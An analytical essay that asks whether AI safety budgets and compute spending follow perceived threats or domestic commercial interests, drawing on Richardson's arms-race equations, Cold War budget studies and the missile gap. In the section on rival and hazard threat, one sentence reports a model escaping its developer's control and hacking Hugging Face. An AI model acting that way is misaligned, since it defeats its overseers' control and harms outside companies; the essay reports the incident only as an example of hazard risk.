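# What sets the pace of AI safety spending and compute purchases: threat or domestic commercial interest

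## The two explanations and the predictions that separate them

Most of the money that companies and governments spend on artificial intelligence (AI) goes to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. Far less goes to safety, meaning the staff and compute used to test those systems, make them reliable and contain them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mostly for chips and data centres. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests new AI systems, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The four companies' planned spending is roughly 73,000 times CAISI's funding.

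The ratio alone proves little, because no one would expect a company building a product to sell and a government office paying test engineers to have similar budgets. The difference in pace is harder to dismiss. The four companies' quarterly outlay grew 84 percent in a year on Fitzgerald's count, while CAISI's allocation stayed at $10 million for three years. The office was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026 but kept the same allocation, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Most documents about it use the older name.

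Two competing explanations of such patterns, external security and domestic pressure, come from the study of arms budgets. The 1980 article *Arms Races* presented them as alternatives in its subtitle.

Under the **threat-driven explanation**, spending rises and falls with the danger that decision-makers perceive. A legislature votes more money when it learns of a rival's new weapon, and less if the weapon turns out not to work. Under the **interest-driven explanation**, spending follows the gains of domestic firms, agencies and politicians, whatever the danger. The budget grows because a chipmaker wants to sell more chips, an agency wants to hire more staff, and a representative wants to open a data centre in the home district.

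The two explanations are easy to confuse when applied to companies, since companies also speak of threats. A search company may have a real fear of losing users to a competitor's chatbot, but that is a fear of losing profit, so its spending belongs under the interest-driven explanation. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) gives two reasons why people keep describing AI as an arms race. The rivalry between the United States and China is growing, and observers project onto nations the fight over market share among a few leading companies.

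Neither explanation settles whether a budget is wise, because a government can respond sincerely to a danger it has misread, and a lobby can win money for something the country happened to need. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, separates rational from suboptimal arming by asking whether a military buildup is the state's best way to achieve security.

### Rival threat and hazard threat

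In AI, "threat" covers two dangers. **Rival threat** is danger from another state's AI capability, which for the United States mostly means China's. **Hazard threat** is danger from AI systems themselves, through accident, misuse or loss of control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that supplies open-source AI tools, according to FedScoop.

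The rival threat and the hazard threat can pull spending in opposite directions. A government that fears China's next model has reason to buy chips quickly, speed up power connections and resist any test that delays a release. A government that fears loss of control has reason to pay for testers, and may want to delay the next large training run. Some purchases serve both aims. Protecting a trained model against theft keeps it from both foreign intelligence services and criminals, and safety researchers need compute for their experiments. But the claim that spending responds to "the threat" can't be tested without specifying which threat. A cut in testing after a Chinese breakthrough would fit a response to the rival threat but count against a response to the hazard threat.

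The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls to keep advanced technology from foreign adversaries. That is about 41 times the 2026 allocation for CAISI, which is in the same department. The difference is what one would expect if Congress worried more about rivals than about hazards. But the bureau's work reaches well beyond AI chips, and a proposal is weaker evidence than an allocation already made.

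### Four kinds of spending figure

That last caveat applies widely, because reports on AI spending mix four kinds of figure.

**Budget authority** is the legal power to commit public money, which Congress gives an agency, usually one fiscal year at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion of discretionary budget authority for two departments and a group of science and trade agencies. That recommendation becomes budget authority only if Congress enacts it. The House bill that would write CAISI into law is an authorising bill, so even if it passed, appropriators would still have to approve the $20 million a year it names.

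An **obligation** is a commitment that binds the government to pay, such as a signed order. Cash leaves the Treasury later, sometimes years later.

A **contract ceiling** is the most that an agency may order under a contract, and it can far exceed what the agency has bought. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization* describes an example from outside the AI race. In August 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs raised the ceiling on its medical-records contract with Oracle Health from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion. By Oracle's account, the department had obligated $9.2 billion under the old ceiling, and the remaining $800 million was permission to order more, not unspent cash. Reporting the new ceiling as a $27 billion purchase would have overstated the government's commitments almost threefold.

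**Capital expenditure** is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. It includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI but leaves out most salaries, so the total counts the chips that a company's safety researchers use but generally not their wages. Estimates also differ. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital expenditure at over $515 billion, while a Turkish financial report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts it at $496.7 billion. The difference of about $18 billion is roughly 1,800 times CAISI's current annual funding.

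These figures cannot meaningfully be added together. A ceiling permits spending that may stretch over a decade, whereas quarterly capital expenditure is money a company has already spent. Some dollars would also be counted twice. When the Pentagon pays a cloud company, the Pentagon records an obligation and the company records revenue, which it may then spend on a data centre. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports a pledge 500 times the size of CAISI's allocation, in a year when the White House's science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Nobody can tell how much of the pledge is new money until it appears as budget authority or obligations.

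Comparisons are safer between figures of the same kind, such as one agency's obligations from year to year or one company's capital expenditure before and after an event. The predictions below therefore concern the direction, timing and content of spending more than its size.

### Six predictions

| Point | Threat-driven explanation | Interest-driven explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing after a shock | Spending changes in the next budget or investment round, and changes more when the shock is worse | Spending follows sales, elections and lobbying; a shock supplies a reason for plans that already existed |
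| What buyers choose, and from whom | Whatever most reduces the danger, from the best supplier, new and foreign ones included | What established or well-connected domestic suppliers already sell |
| Security against profit | Governments block profitable sales, and companies delay profitable products | The sale or the product goes ahead, or the restriction has a gap where the money is |
| A receding threat | Spending falls after a lag | Spending holds up, and its defenders find another reason for it |
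| Who first voices the threat | People with evidence and no stake in the budget, such as independent scientists | The firms, agencies and politicians who would gain from the budget |
| Countries without a rival | Little spending to match anyone; safety spending may still occur, because hazards cross borders | Spending wherever an industry or a seller can obtain it |

Dates seem easiest to check, but they can mislead. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the CAISI bill, cited the attack at a House hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when he said that the office would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. It also reports that he had offered and withdrawn an amendment for the same sum the month before, so the attack gave him a better argument for a figure he already had in mind. The unchanged $10 million in November doesn't show that Congress ignored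 the attack, because annual appropriations respond slowly and a disclosure in July comes too late for the fiscal year then ending. If the laws for fiscal 2027 and 2028 repeat the figure, that will be strong evidence against the threat-driven explanation, at least for hazards.

What officials buy can distinguish the two explanations better than when they buy it. The threat explanation predicts that officials who fear accidents will buy tests, monitoring and secure facilities, even from small firms little known in Washington, and that those who fear a rival's army will buy what soldiers can use against it. Buying general-purpose products from the same suppliers year after year would support the commercial-interest explanation, though a large supplier may also be the only one able to deliver.

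Cases where security and profit conflict come closest to an experiment, because the two explanations then predict different decisions. These cases are hard to interpret because firms do not share one interest. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says that the race with China helps American AI firms as a group, but that export controls on chips shut companies such as Nvidia and Oracle out of a large market. American developers of AI models may gain when Chinese competitors have fewer chips. The survival of a control therefore does not prove that security outweighed commercial interest. Judging that also requires knowing who lobbied on each side and how much each stood to lose.

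A receding threat would be a good test of the two explanations, but there has not yet been a clear case in AI, because China is still competing and accidents still happen. The Cold War is more useful here because it had both scares and thaws.

Who speaks first is hard to interpret because the people who know about a danger often have a stake in the response. An engineer at an AI company will usually see a dangerous behaviour before any official does, and the engineer's employer will gain or lose by the response. Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request could reflect worry about hazards or a preference for a federal tester over stricter law, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

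The last row of the table covers what the Bennett School calls middle powers, a group that includes every OECD and middle-income country except the United States and China. These countries have no frontier race to win, but many of them still spend on AI. The threat-driven explanation could explain this spending if they fear dependence on foreign technology, which a hostile or unreliable supplier could cut off. In that case, they should buy from domestic firms, or at least from several foreign ones. AI Now points out that Nvidia coined the phrase "sovereign AI" for national efforts to build AI at home, and that Nvidia sells the chips for them. A government that places its largest order with an American chipmaker has not done much to reduce its dependence on American technology.

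### Inertia and opportunity

Two further explanations can produce the same patterns with neither a threat nor a lobby behind them.

**Budget inertia** is the tendency of this year's budget to repeat last year's with a small change. Officials have little time, last year's figure already has defenders, and a large change invites a fight. Inertia can look like commercial interest, because spending stays up after a danger has gone, or like a steady response to a steady threat. Inertia would produce CAISI's three identical allocations, so those alone don't require supposing that anyone lobbied to keep the office small. It is a serious candidate for explaining public budgets but a poor one for the data-centre boom, because it cannot account for an 84 percent rise in a year.

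**Technological opportunity** means that spending rises because the technology starts to work. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103 percent and Amazon's 39 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Google also said that demand for its data centres exceeded supply. A company in that position would build more even if China had no AI industry and the US government gave it no special treatment.

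Opportunity is hard to distinguish from threat because one event can create both. A rival's impressive new model frightens officials and also shows buyers what the technology can do, so purchases rise afterwards whichever motive drove them. Opportunity is even harder to distinguish from interest, because a private company that pursues an opportunity is pursuing its interest. The useful distinction is between profit from customers and gains that depend on political choices, such as subsidies, protected contracts or relief from regulation. If opportunity drives spending, money should go wherever returns look good, regardless of country or political connections, and stop when returns disappoint.

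A test of that may be under way. Amazon, Google and Meta's combined capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations by $45.2 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Together with Microsoft, they lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. If investors keep objecting, companies that build for returns should trim their plans, while companies that believe national survival depends on building should press on or ask for public money. A company might also ask for public money out of self-interest, so such a request would be harder to interpret than a cut in spending.

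Supply delays can also reduce planned spending when neither the threat nor commercial interest has weakened. Microsoft, for example, lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside providers were late in delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald notes.

### When interests shape the threat

The two explanations are hard to test against each other mainly because the first definition includes the phrase "as decision-makers perceive it". If those who gain from spending can influence what officials fear, both explanations predict the same budget. For example, a firm that would profit from a larger programme might warn officials about a rival, and the officials might sincerely believe the warning and approve the money. A historian who later read their letters would find real alarm and a budget that followed it.

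A little algebra helps. Let *D* be the actual danger, *I* the strength of the interests that gain from spending, *P* the threat that officials perceive and *B* the budget. Suppose that perception depends on the danger and on the efforts of the interested, and that the budget depends on perception and on direct pressure:

*P* = *D* + *kI*

*B* = *bP* + *cI*

Putting the first line into the second gives

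*B* = *bD* + (*bk* + *c*)*I*

If officials ignore direct pressure altogether, *c* is zero and they respond only to the threat they perceive. But if *k* is large, most of the movement in the budget still comes from *I*. A researcher who compares budgets with perceptions will find a perfect match and credit the threat, while another may find that budgets track the fortunes of contractors nearly as well and credit the interests. Such a budget literally fits the threat-driven explanation, even though interest causes most of the change in the threat officials perceive.

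AI Now argues that something like this has happened in American AI policy. The race argument is the claim that the United States must spend more or regulate less because China would otherwise win in AI. According to AI Now, industry-motivated actors have been the main users of this argument since the mid-2010s, and they used it against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. The argument now also supports subsidies and direct investment. These examples show who used the argument and when, but not that it changed a vote or that the people making it disbelieved it. Threat inflation means overstating a danger in a way that benefits the person who states it. It doesn't require dishonesty, because a chief executive may find it easy to believe a claim that is profitable.

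In some cases the people who gain and the people who judge the danger are hard to tell apart. The Associated Press notes that President Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior AI policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists who had invested in technology. Both have since left those posts. An observer cannot treat the White House's view of the threat from China during their tenure as independent of the industry's, although their careers do not prove that they misjudged it.

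The distortion can run the other way for hazard threat, making *k* negative, because firms that want to sell quickly have reason to make the danger look small. The budget also matters, because much of what officials know about hazards comes from testing. An office with little money runs few tests, and its short list of findings then becomes an argument for keeping it small. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that critics fear the government may mute its findings in deference to the industry. If they are right, low spending on safety would help keep concern about hazards low, which would seem to justify the low spending.

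Some evidence can still separate the two explanations. The most valuable is a measure of *D* that those who gain from the budget do not control, such as intelligence that later proved right or wrong, independent tests of Chinese models, or reports from the victims of an AI accident. The threat-driven explanation becomes more likely if budgets track such measures even where official speeches do not, and less likely if budgets track speeches that the measures contradict.

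Dated internal documents are nearly as good. If a data centre was planned before the threat later cited to justify it, that threat cannot have prompted the plan. Actions that require a sacrifice are also better evidence than statements. Halting a profitable product over a hazard is stronger evidence than only warning about the hazard, because the company gives up money to do it. A government likewise makes a sacrifice when it blocks a sale over the objections of a firm it normally favours.

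Comparing countries can hold one cause roughly constant while the other varies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, reports funding of £66 million per financial year, about eight times the American allocation. Both countries face hazards from largely the same American models, so the hazard cannot explain the difference. British officials may take the hazard more seriously, but they also have a smaller domestic AI industry to offend. Telling these reasons apart requires the records of how each government set the amount.

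## Cold War arms budgets, where the dispute was first tested

Scholars were trying to separate threat from domestic interest long before AI companies existed. Cold War military budgets are better suited to this than AI spending because the figures cover decades, the rival was obvious, and later evidence showed which fears were justified. Most of the tests start from the best-known action-reaction model, published in 1939 by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist. In an action-reaction model, each state's arms spending responds to its rival's.

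### Richardson's equations

Suppose that two states, X and Y, spend *x* and *y* a year on arms. Richardson described how the two sums change with a pair of equations:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The left-hand sides are rates of change. If *dx/dt* equals 3, X's annual spending is growing by 3 units a year. Each right-hand side adds up three influences:

- *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. With *k* at 0.2, an extra 10 units of spending by Y adds 2 units a year to the growth of X's budget.
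- *α* and *β* measure fatigue, the drag that a state's own military burden puts on further increases. The more X already spends, the harder its taxpayers resist.
- *g* and *h* stand for pressure to arm that would exist even if the other side had no weapons. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind. Later researchers put there anything that does not depend on the rival's arms, including the efforts of a domestic arms industry.

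The threat-driven explanation attributes most arms spending to *k* and *l*, and the interest-driven explanation attributes most of it to *g* and *h*. But a border dispute or fear of a third state would also raise *g*, so a large *g* doesn't prove that anyone lobbied.

Spending stops changing when both rates are zero, which requires

*αx* = *ky* + *g*

*βy* = *lx* + *h*

The second line gives *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*β*. Putting that into the first line and multiplying by *β* gives *αβx* = *klx* + *kh* + *βg*. Collecting the terms in *x*, and doing the same for *y*, gives the equilibrium:

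*x*\* = (*βg* + *kh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*)

*y*\* = (*αh* + *lg*)/(*αβ* − *kl*)

The two states' spending settles there only if *αβ*, the product of their fatigue coefficients, exceeds *kl*, the product of their reaction coefficients. If X raises its spending by one unit, the level at which Y would settle rises by *l*/*β*. Y's increase then raises X's own settling level by *k*/*α* times that amount, or *kl*/(*αβ*). If this product is below one, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and spending settles. If it is above one, each round is larger and spending keeps rising until something outside the model stops it.

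The formal proof gives the same answer. Gaps between actual spending and equilibrium grow or shrink as *e*^(*λt*), where *λ* solves *λ*² + (*α* + *β*)*λ* + (*αβ* − *kl*) = 0. When all four coefficients are positive, this equation has two real roots, whose sum, −(*α* + *β*), is negative and whose product is *αβ* − *kl*. Both roots are therefore negative, and the gaps shrink to zero, exactly when *αβ* > *kl*.

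### A domestic push that looks like a race

Let *k* = *l* = 0.2, *α* = *β* = 0.4 and *g* = *h* = 10. Then *αβ* (0.16) exceeds *kl* (0.04), so the pair is stable, and each state settles at (4 + 2)/0.12 = 50.

Suppose arms makers in X win over a few more legislators, and *g* rises to 15. Nothing has changed in Y, including its conduct toward X. X's new resting level is (6 + 2)/0.12, or about 66.7, and Y's is (4 + 3)/0.12, or about 58.3. Solving the equations over time gives the path from the old levels to the new ones.

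| Years after *g* rises | X's spending | Y's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Final level | 66.7 | 58.3 |

A domestic lobby in X started the rise in both budgets. The budgets climb together for more than a decade, so a plot of the two columns would look like an arms race, and officials in each country could point to the other's figures. Of X's total rise of 16.7, 12.5 comes directly from the lobby and 4.2 from X's reaction to Y's reaction. The threat-driven explanation is correct for Y, whose officials are responding to real weapons. The same race can thus be driven by domestic interests in one country and by threat in the other.

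The two budgets can also be correlated when neither state reacts to the other. If *k* and *l* are zero and *g* and *h* are 20, each state again settles at 50. If a worldwide boom then increases both governments' revenue and raises *g* and *h* to 24, both budgets rise to 60.

The one clue in the table is that X's budget changes before Y's. A researcher with good annual data might notice this order, and several of the statistical tests rely on this kind of evidence.

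### Do rivals react to each other's budgets?

Because budgets are set annually, the model is written in yearly steps, in which this year's spending equals (1 − *α*) times last year's, plus *k* times the rival's spending last year, plus *g*. The first term represents budget inertia. If *α* is 0.4, 60 percent of last year's budget carries over whatever the rival does. A test for reaction therefore has to show that the rival's past spending helps predict this year's budget after controlling for the state's own past spending.

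Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied a test of this kind to twelve pairs of states that scholars commonly described as arms races. In most pairs, the two states' spending was independent. Some pairs showed interdependence, but even there the data did not support Richardson's particular equations. Majeski and Jones suggested a more general model in which a reaction can spread over several years.

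That null result damages the action-reaction model more than a positive result would have helped it. In the worked example, the test would detect a link between X and Y because each reacts to the other, even though a lobby started the race. A link therefore doesn't show how a race began, but the absence of one in pairs that experts had picked out as races removes the main evidence for reaction. The result is still weaker than it sounds, because annual series are short and a test with a few dozen observations can easily miss a real but modest reaction. Governments may also respond to a rival's weapons, bases or alliances without responding to its total budget.

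Arms-race researchers have studied Greece and Turkey more than almost any other pair of countries. The two neighbours have long-standing disputes over the Aegean and Cyprus and have come close to fighting several times, so if rivals anywhere set their military spending in response to each other, these two should. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, tested whether the two countries' military spending was cointegrated, meaning that each series wanders over time but some combination of them stays stable. They found some form of cointegration, but not the kind that Richardson's equations imply, in which each side's spending rises in response to the other's.

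Military spending in Greece and Turkey can be linked for reasons other than rivalry. Both countries belong to NATO, and for years the US Congress kept military aid to Greece and Turkey in a ratio of seven to ten. A donor's formula like this could link their spending even if neither country was responding to the other.

Richardson's equations may also be the wrong tool for this pair. They are linear, so one state's spending cannot jump unless the rival's spending or some outside influence jumps too, and real military budgets often do jump. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, replaced the equations with a repeated game in which each country chooses either a high or a low share of military spending, which gives four possible states. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing high whatever the other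 does, although both would prefer that both choose low. A government in that position might keep spending high for years without adjusting to its rival's yearly figures, and a regression on yearly figures would show no reaction even though the threat was the reason for the spending.

Small choices about the data also change the answer. Allowing for a shift in Greek defence policy around 1985, when the country's public finances were worsening, can produce evidence of an arms race where a simpler model had produced little. A result that depends on one such allowance is hard to rely on as evidence for or against a race.

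The model did no better when tested on the superpowers. *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic* (Cusack and Ward, 1981) compares a modified Richardson arms-race model with a domestic model, in which leaders use the military budget partly to manage political and economic conditions at home. For 1949 to 1978, the arms-race model did poorly for all three countries, while the domestic model received considerable support for the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union held no competitive elections, so any domestic pressures on its military budget did not depend on voters.

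Cusack and Ward ran their comparison on three sets of spending estimates, two from research institutes in Stockholm and London and one from the defence analyst William T. Lee. The choice of data made a considerable difference, especially for Soviet spending. Hardly anyone believed the military budgets the Soviet Union published, so outsiders had to make their own estimates. A test of whether Washington reacted to Moscow therefore also depends on whether the researcher's estimate of Soviet spending resembles what Washington believed at the time.

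### Elections, jobs and arms makers

A failure of Richardson's model doesn't by itself establish the interest-driven explanation. *Arms Races* pointed out in 1980 that the best-known formal models all assumed that action and reaction between two nations explained a race, so testing domestic causes required measuring them.

The classic attempt is *The Political Economy of US Military Spending* (1979), Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack's study of American spending from 1948 to 1976. They used an election variable to test whether spending followed the presidential calendar, and a demand variable to test whether governments used military orders to prop up the economy when private demand was weak. A third, the constituency variable, stood for pressure for more military spending from institutions that depended on it. All three belong in Richardson's *g* because none depends on Soviet actions. Nincic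 and Cusack found that spending rose as elections approached, and they concluded that the economic and institutional pressures mattered too.

The period contains only eight presidential elections, so a couple of unusual ones can produce a pattern. It also contains two large wars, in Korea and Vietnam, which cost far more than any election-related change in spending. The finding needed to be replicated elsewhere, and many researchers tried to do so.

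Studies have disagreed about how elections affect military spending. Klomp (2022), in *Political budget cycles in military expenditures*, pooled more than two hundred estimates and found a weak tendency for spending to fall as elections approach. Incumbents have reasons to move the budget in either direction. Orders for domestic arms makers create jobs and profits before the vote, but voters in peacetime usually care more about welfare, health and schools, which military cuts can help pay for. Klomp found no sign that journals had favoured one result over the other, perhaps because theory allows for both.

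The average hides differences that bear on both explanations. Election-year spending tends to rise in countries where the defence industry has political influence and economic weight, and also in countries that face serious security risks. The election-year effect was positive during the Cold War and negative afterwards, which Klomp attributes to a change in how voters viewed their security.

An arms industry makes such a difference because governments have a vote-buying motive for purchasing weapons only where voters make them. By Klomp's account, firms in seven countries, among them the United States, Russia, China and France, earn more than 80 percent of the revenue in the world arms market. Elsewhere, a government that buys weapons before an election mostly creates jobs abroad.

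In his farewell address of January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex", which became the usual name for the ties between armed forces, arms makers and the politicians who fund both. Klomp describes a revolving door in the United States, where former defence executives take senior government posts and retired officers join company boards. He also notes that in many arms-producing countries the industry is among the largest contributors to election campaigns.

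In *Do Elections Cause Military Spending to Go Up or Down?*, Klomp and de Haan (2024) tested the same question on new data from 93 democracies between 1980 and 2018. They used a finite mixture model, which groups countries by how they respond instead of estimating one average for all of them. Countries with security risks or a significant defence industry were the most likely to raise military spending in an election year, while the others were more likely to cut it.

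The election studies don't settle which explanation is right. An election-year rise in arms spending in a threatened country may mean that voters reward a government for protecting them. Serious threats and strong arms industries also tend to occur together, because a threatened country has a reason to build its own arms industry, and the industry then has a reason to stress the threat. South Korea and Israel each have both. Separating the two influences would require more countries with a strong arms industry and no serious enemy, such as Sweden after the Cold War, but there are few of them.

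### Measuring danger without asking the generals

The better evidence for the threat-driven explanation comes from researchers who stopped using the rival's budget to measure danger. *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) analyzes 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 in two steps.

They first estimated each country's probability of a fatal military dispute with another state in each year, using a model of conflict between pairs of countries. The model drew on liberal theories of international relations, in which democracies and trading partners are less likely to fight each other, and on realist theories, which centre on power and alliances. They then tested whether that probability predicted military spending, alongside other influences such as arms races, friendly countries' defence budgets, actual fighting,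 civil war, democracy and the size of the economy.

The probability of a fatal dispute predicted military spending well. An increase of one percentage point went with a 3 percent rise in spending. For a country with a military budget of $10 billion, an increase in the risk from 2 to 5 percent would mean roughly $900 million more a year.

The probability in Nordhaus and colleagues' study does not depend on what defence ministers claimed, so the design avoids the circularity of comparing budgets with officials' own fears. The design is also prospective, so it does not count a war already under way as a threat that explains the cost of fighting it.

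But a result across 165 countries describes general tendencies. It can explain why a state with hostile neighbours spends more than one without, but leave open whether a lobby added a fifth to the American budget in a particular year. It also has no bearing on what the money bought.

Spending totals also don't measure competition over weapon quality. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) deals with states that compete to develop new weapons instead of stockpiling existing ones. In such a race, the danger is falling behind. A rival becomes more dangerous if it makes a breakthrough without raising its budget, and a government may respond by expanding its own research. A regression on the two budgets would not show this reaction, because the rival's spending did not change.

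*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Determinants Influencing Military Expenditure* (Bachtiar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with about 20,000 observations in total. The significant drivers of military budgets were war, the presence of enemies and the current level of military spending. The effect of current spending is what inertia would produce. Arms exports showed no strong link to spending, but this is only mild evidence against the interest-driven explanation, because exports are a poor measure of an industry's influence at home. A firm that sells everything to its own government may have more reason to lobby it than a firm with customers abroad.

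In the same analysis, "enemies" mattered, but a separate variable for "threats" did not correlate strongly with spending. The difference presumably comes from how the original studies coded the two words. This is a reason not to read much into any single number in this field, including Nordhaus and colleagues' 3 percent.

### The missile gap

Statistics cannot show how a fear arose or who encouraged it. For that, historians have a well-documented case.

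In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. US intelligence had little idea how many of these missiles the Soviets were building. Official estimates over the next few years allowed for as many as 500 in the early 1960s, more than the United States then planned to have. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap". The Air Force, which would operate most of any new American missiles, usually gave higher figures for the Soviet force than the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

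Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. Secret U-2 flights over Soviet territory had found very few missile sites, but he could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights. His critics therefore argued in public from high estimates, while the best evidence against those estimates stayed secret.

Satellite evidence showed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. In a September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States.

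The interest-driven explanation predicts that spending will continue after the danger behind it disappears, and spending largely did. Kennedy had asked Congress in March 1961 for money to speed up two missile programmes, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-based Polaris. He did not reverse that decision after the new estimate. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

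There were other dangers, however. A crisis over Berlin was under way when the September 1961 estimate came out, and the Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. The Soviet Union then built land-based missiles so quickly that it overtook the American total around the end of the decade. A planner who ignored the low 1961 count and kept building could claim afterwards to have been right, and it is hard to prove that he was not preparing for the later danger.

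The effect of threat inflation can be calculated from Richardson's equations. In the earlier example, both sides settle at 50. If officials in X come to believe that Y has 50% more weapons than it really has, they react to 1.5*y*, which has the same effect as raising *k* from 0.2 to 0.3. X now settles at (4 + 3)/0.10 = 70 and Y at (4 + 2)/0.10 = 60. Y's real arsenal has grown by a fifth in response to X's buildup, so the exaggeration has become partly true. A researcher who later fitted the equations to the real budgets would find a reaction coefficient of 0.3 and report that X was highly sensitive to the threat from Y, when a third of that sensitivity came from the false estimate.

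### Coalitions that exaggerate foreign danger

The missile gap could have been an isolated mistake. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general account of such episodes, explaining why great powers expand and arm beyond what serves them.

His answer starts with groups, such as a navy, a colonial office or a steel industry, that each gain a great deal from one programme. None is strong enough to govern alone, so each backs the others' programmes in return for support for its own, which political scientists call logrolling. The cost falls mainly on taxpayers, who are numerous and badly organised, and who each lose only a little.

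Suppose three groups each want only their own programme, which costs 12 and is worth 8 to the group. For every programme, each group pays 1 in tax and the rest of the public pays 9 in total. If the groups strike a bargain to fund all three, each gains 8, pays 3 and comes out 5 ahead. The rest of the public pays 27 and gets nothing, so the country as a whole loses 12.

Such a coalition needs a reason to give the public, and a foreign threat works well. Snyder argues that these coalitions spread strategic myths that security requires expansion, that one small defeat will make allies fall one after another, or that whoever attacks first will win. Military services and foreign ministries also control much of the information that could refute those claims. Over time, some leaders start to believe their own propaganda, and others cannot retreat from it because they have persuaded the voters.

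Snyder expected the worst results in what he called cartelised systems, where a few concentrated interests share power and face little outside scrutiny. His leading example is Germany before the First World War. Industrialists wanted a battle fleet and landowners wanted tariffs on grain, and the bargain between them helped antagonise Britain and Russia at the same time. Democracies do better in his account, because voters bear the burden and a free press can test the claims. But he also traces America's worldwide commitments in the Cold War partly to a bargain between politicians who cared most about Europe and others who cared most about Asia.

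Snyder's account fits the missile gap fairly well. An armed service, its contractors and an opposition party all gained from the same alarm, and secrecy hid the evidence against it. But Snyder worked from case studies of five great powers, and such cases are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. The Soviet Union had also occupied Eastern Europe and tested a hydrogen bomb, so a critic can accept that logrolling inflated some American programmes and still argue that any government in Washington would have armed heavily in the 1950s, even without an arms lobby.

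### Honest mistakes

Leaders can also overrate a danger without any help from those who profit. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes how officials fit ambiguous evidence to what they already expect of a rival. Evidence about Soviet strength was ambiguous in the late 1950s because the Soviet Union concealed its forces. Americans who believed in a missile gap were accepting the claims of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

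Overestimating the threat can even be sensible. Suppose an official sees a one-in-ten chance that the gap is real, and being unprepared for it would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 10, so a buildup that costs 8 and removes that loss is worth buying, even though the official thinks the missiles probably don't exist. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, defended the buildup with much the same argument in 1967. He conceded that the United States had acquired more missiles than it turned out to need, because it had been unsure of Soviet plans and had to prepare for the worst.

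Honest error can, in principle, be distinguished from self-interested exaggeration. People who are honestly mistaken should revise their view when better evidence arrives, and the agencies did revise their estimates in 1961, though the missile programme hardly changed in response. Honest errors should also include both overestimates and underestimates. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who favoured a strong nuclear force, argued in 1974 that official forecasts through most of the 1960s had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. If he was right, American estimates were too high and then too low, which looks more like poor information and overcorrection than sustained exaggeration.

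The pattern of errors within the government is harder to attribute to ambiguous evidence alone. If the services were all reading the same evidence, their estimates should not have lined up with their budget interests, but they tended to. This suggests that interest affected which honest mistake each service made. Superiors could have caused this just by questioning an intelligence officer's low estimates more closely than high ones.

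### What carries over to AI

The Cold War studies are about government spending on things that only governments buy. Most of the money in AI is private, so Richardson's terms mean something different there.

Of the model's terms, fatigue changes most between missiles and data centres. A missile earns nothing, so each one makes the next harder to afford, whereas a data centre can bring in revenue that pays for another. In the worked example, halving *α* and *β* to 0.2 makes *αβ* equal to *kl*, so the equilibrium disappears and each side's spending grows by 10 units a year without end. Two companies whose customers pay for their purchases could therefore keep raising their spending long after two governments would have stopped, even if neither their fear of each other nor the pressure from lobbies increased. Investors, electricity supply or disappointing sales would set the limit.

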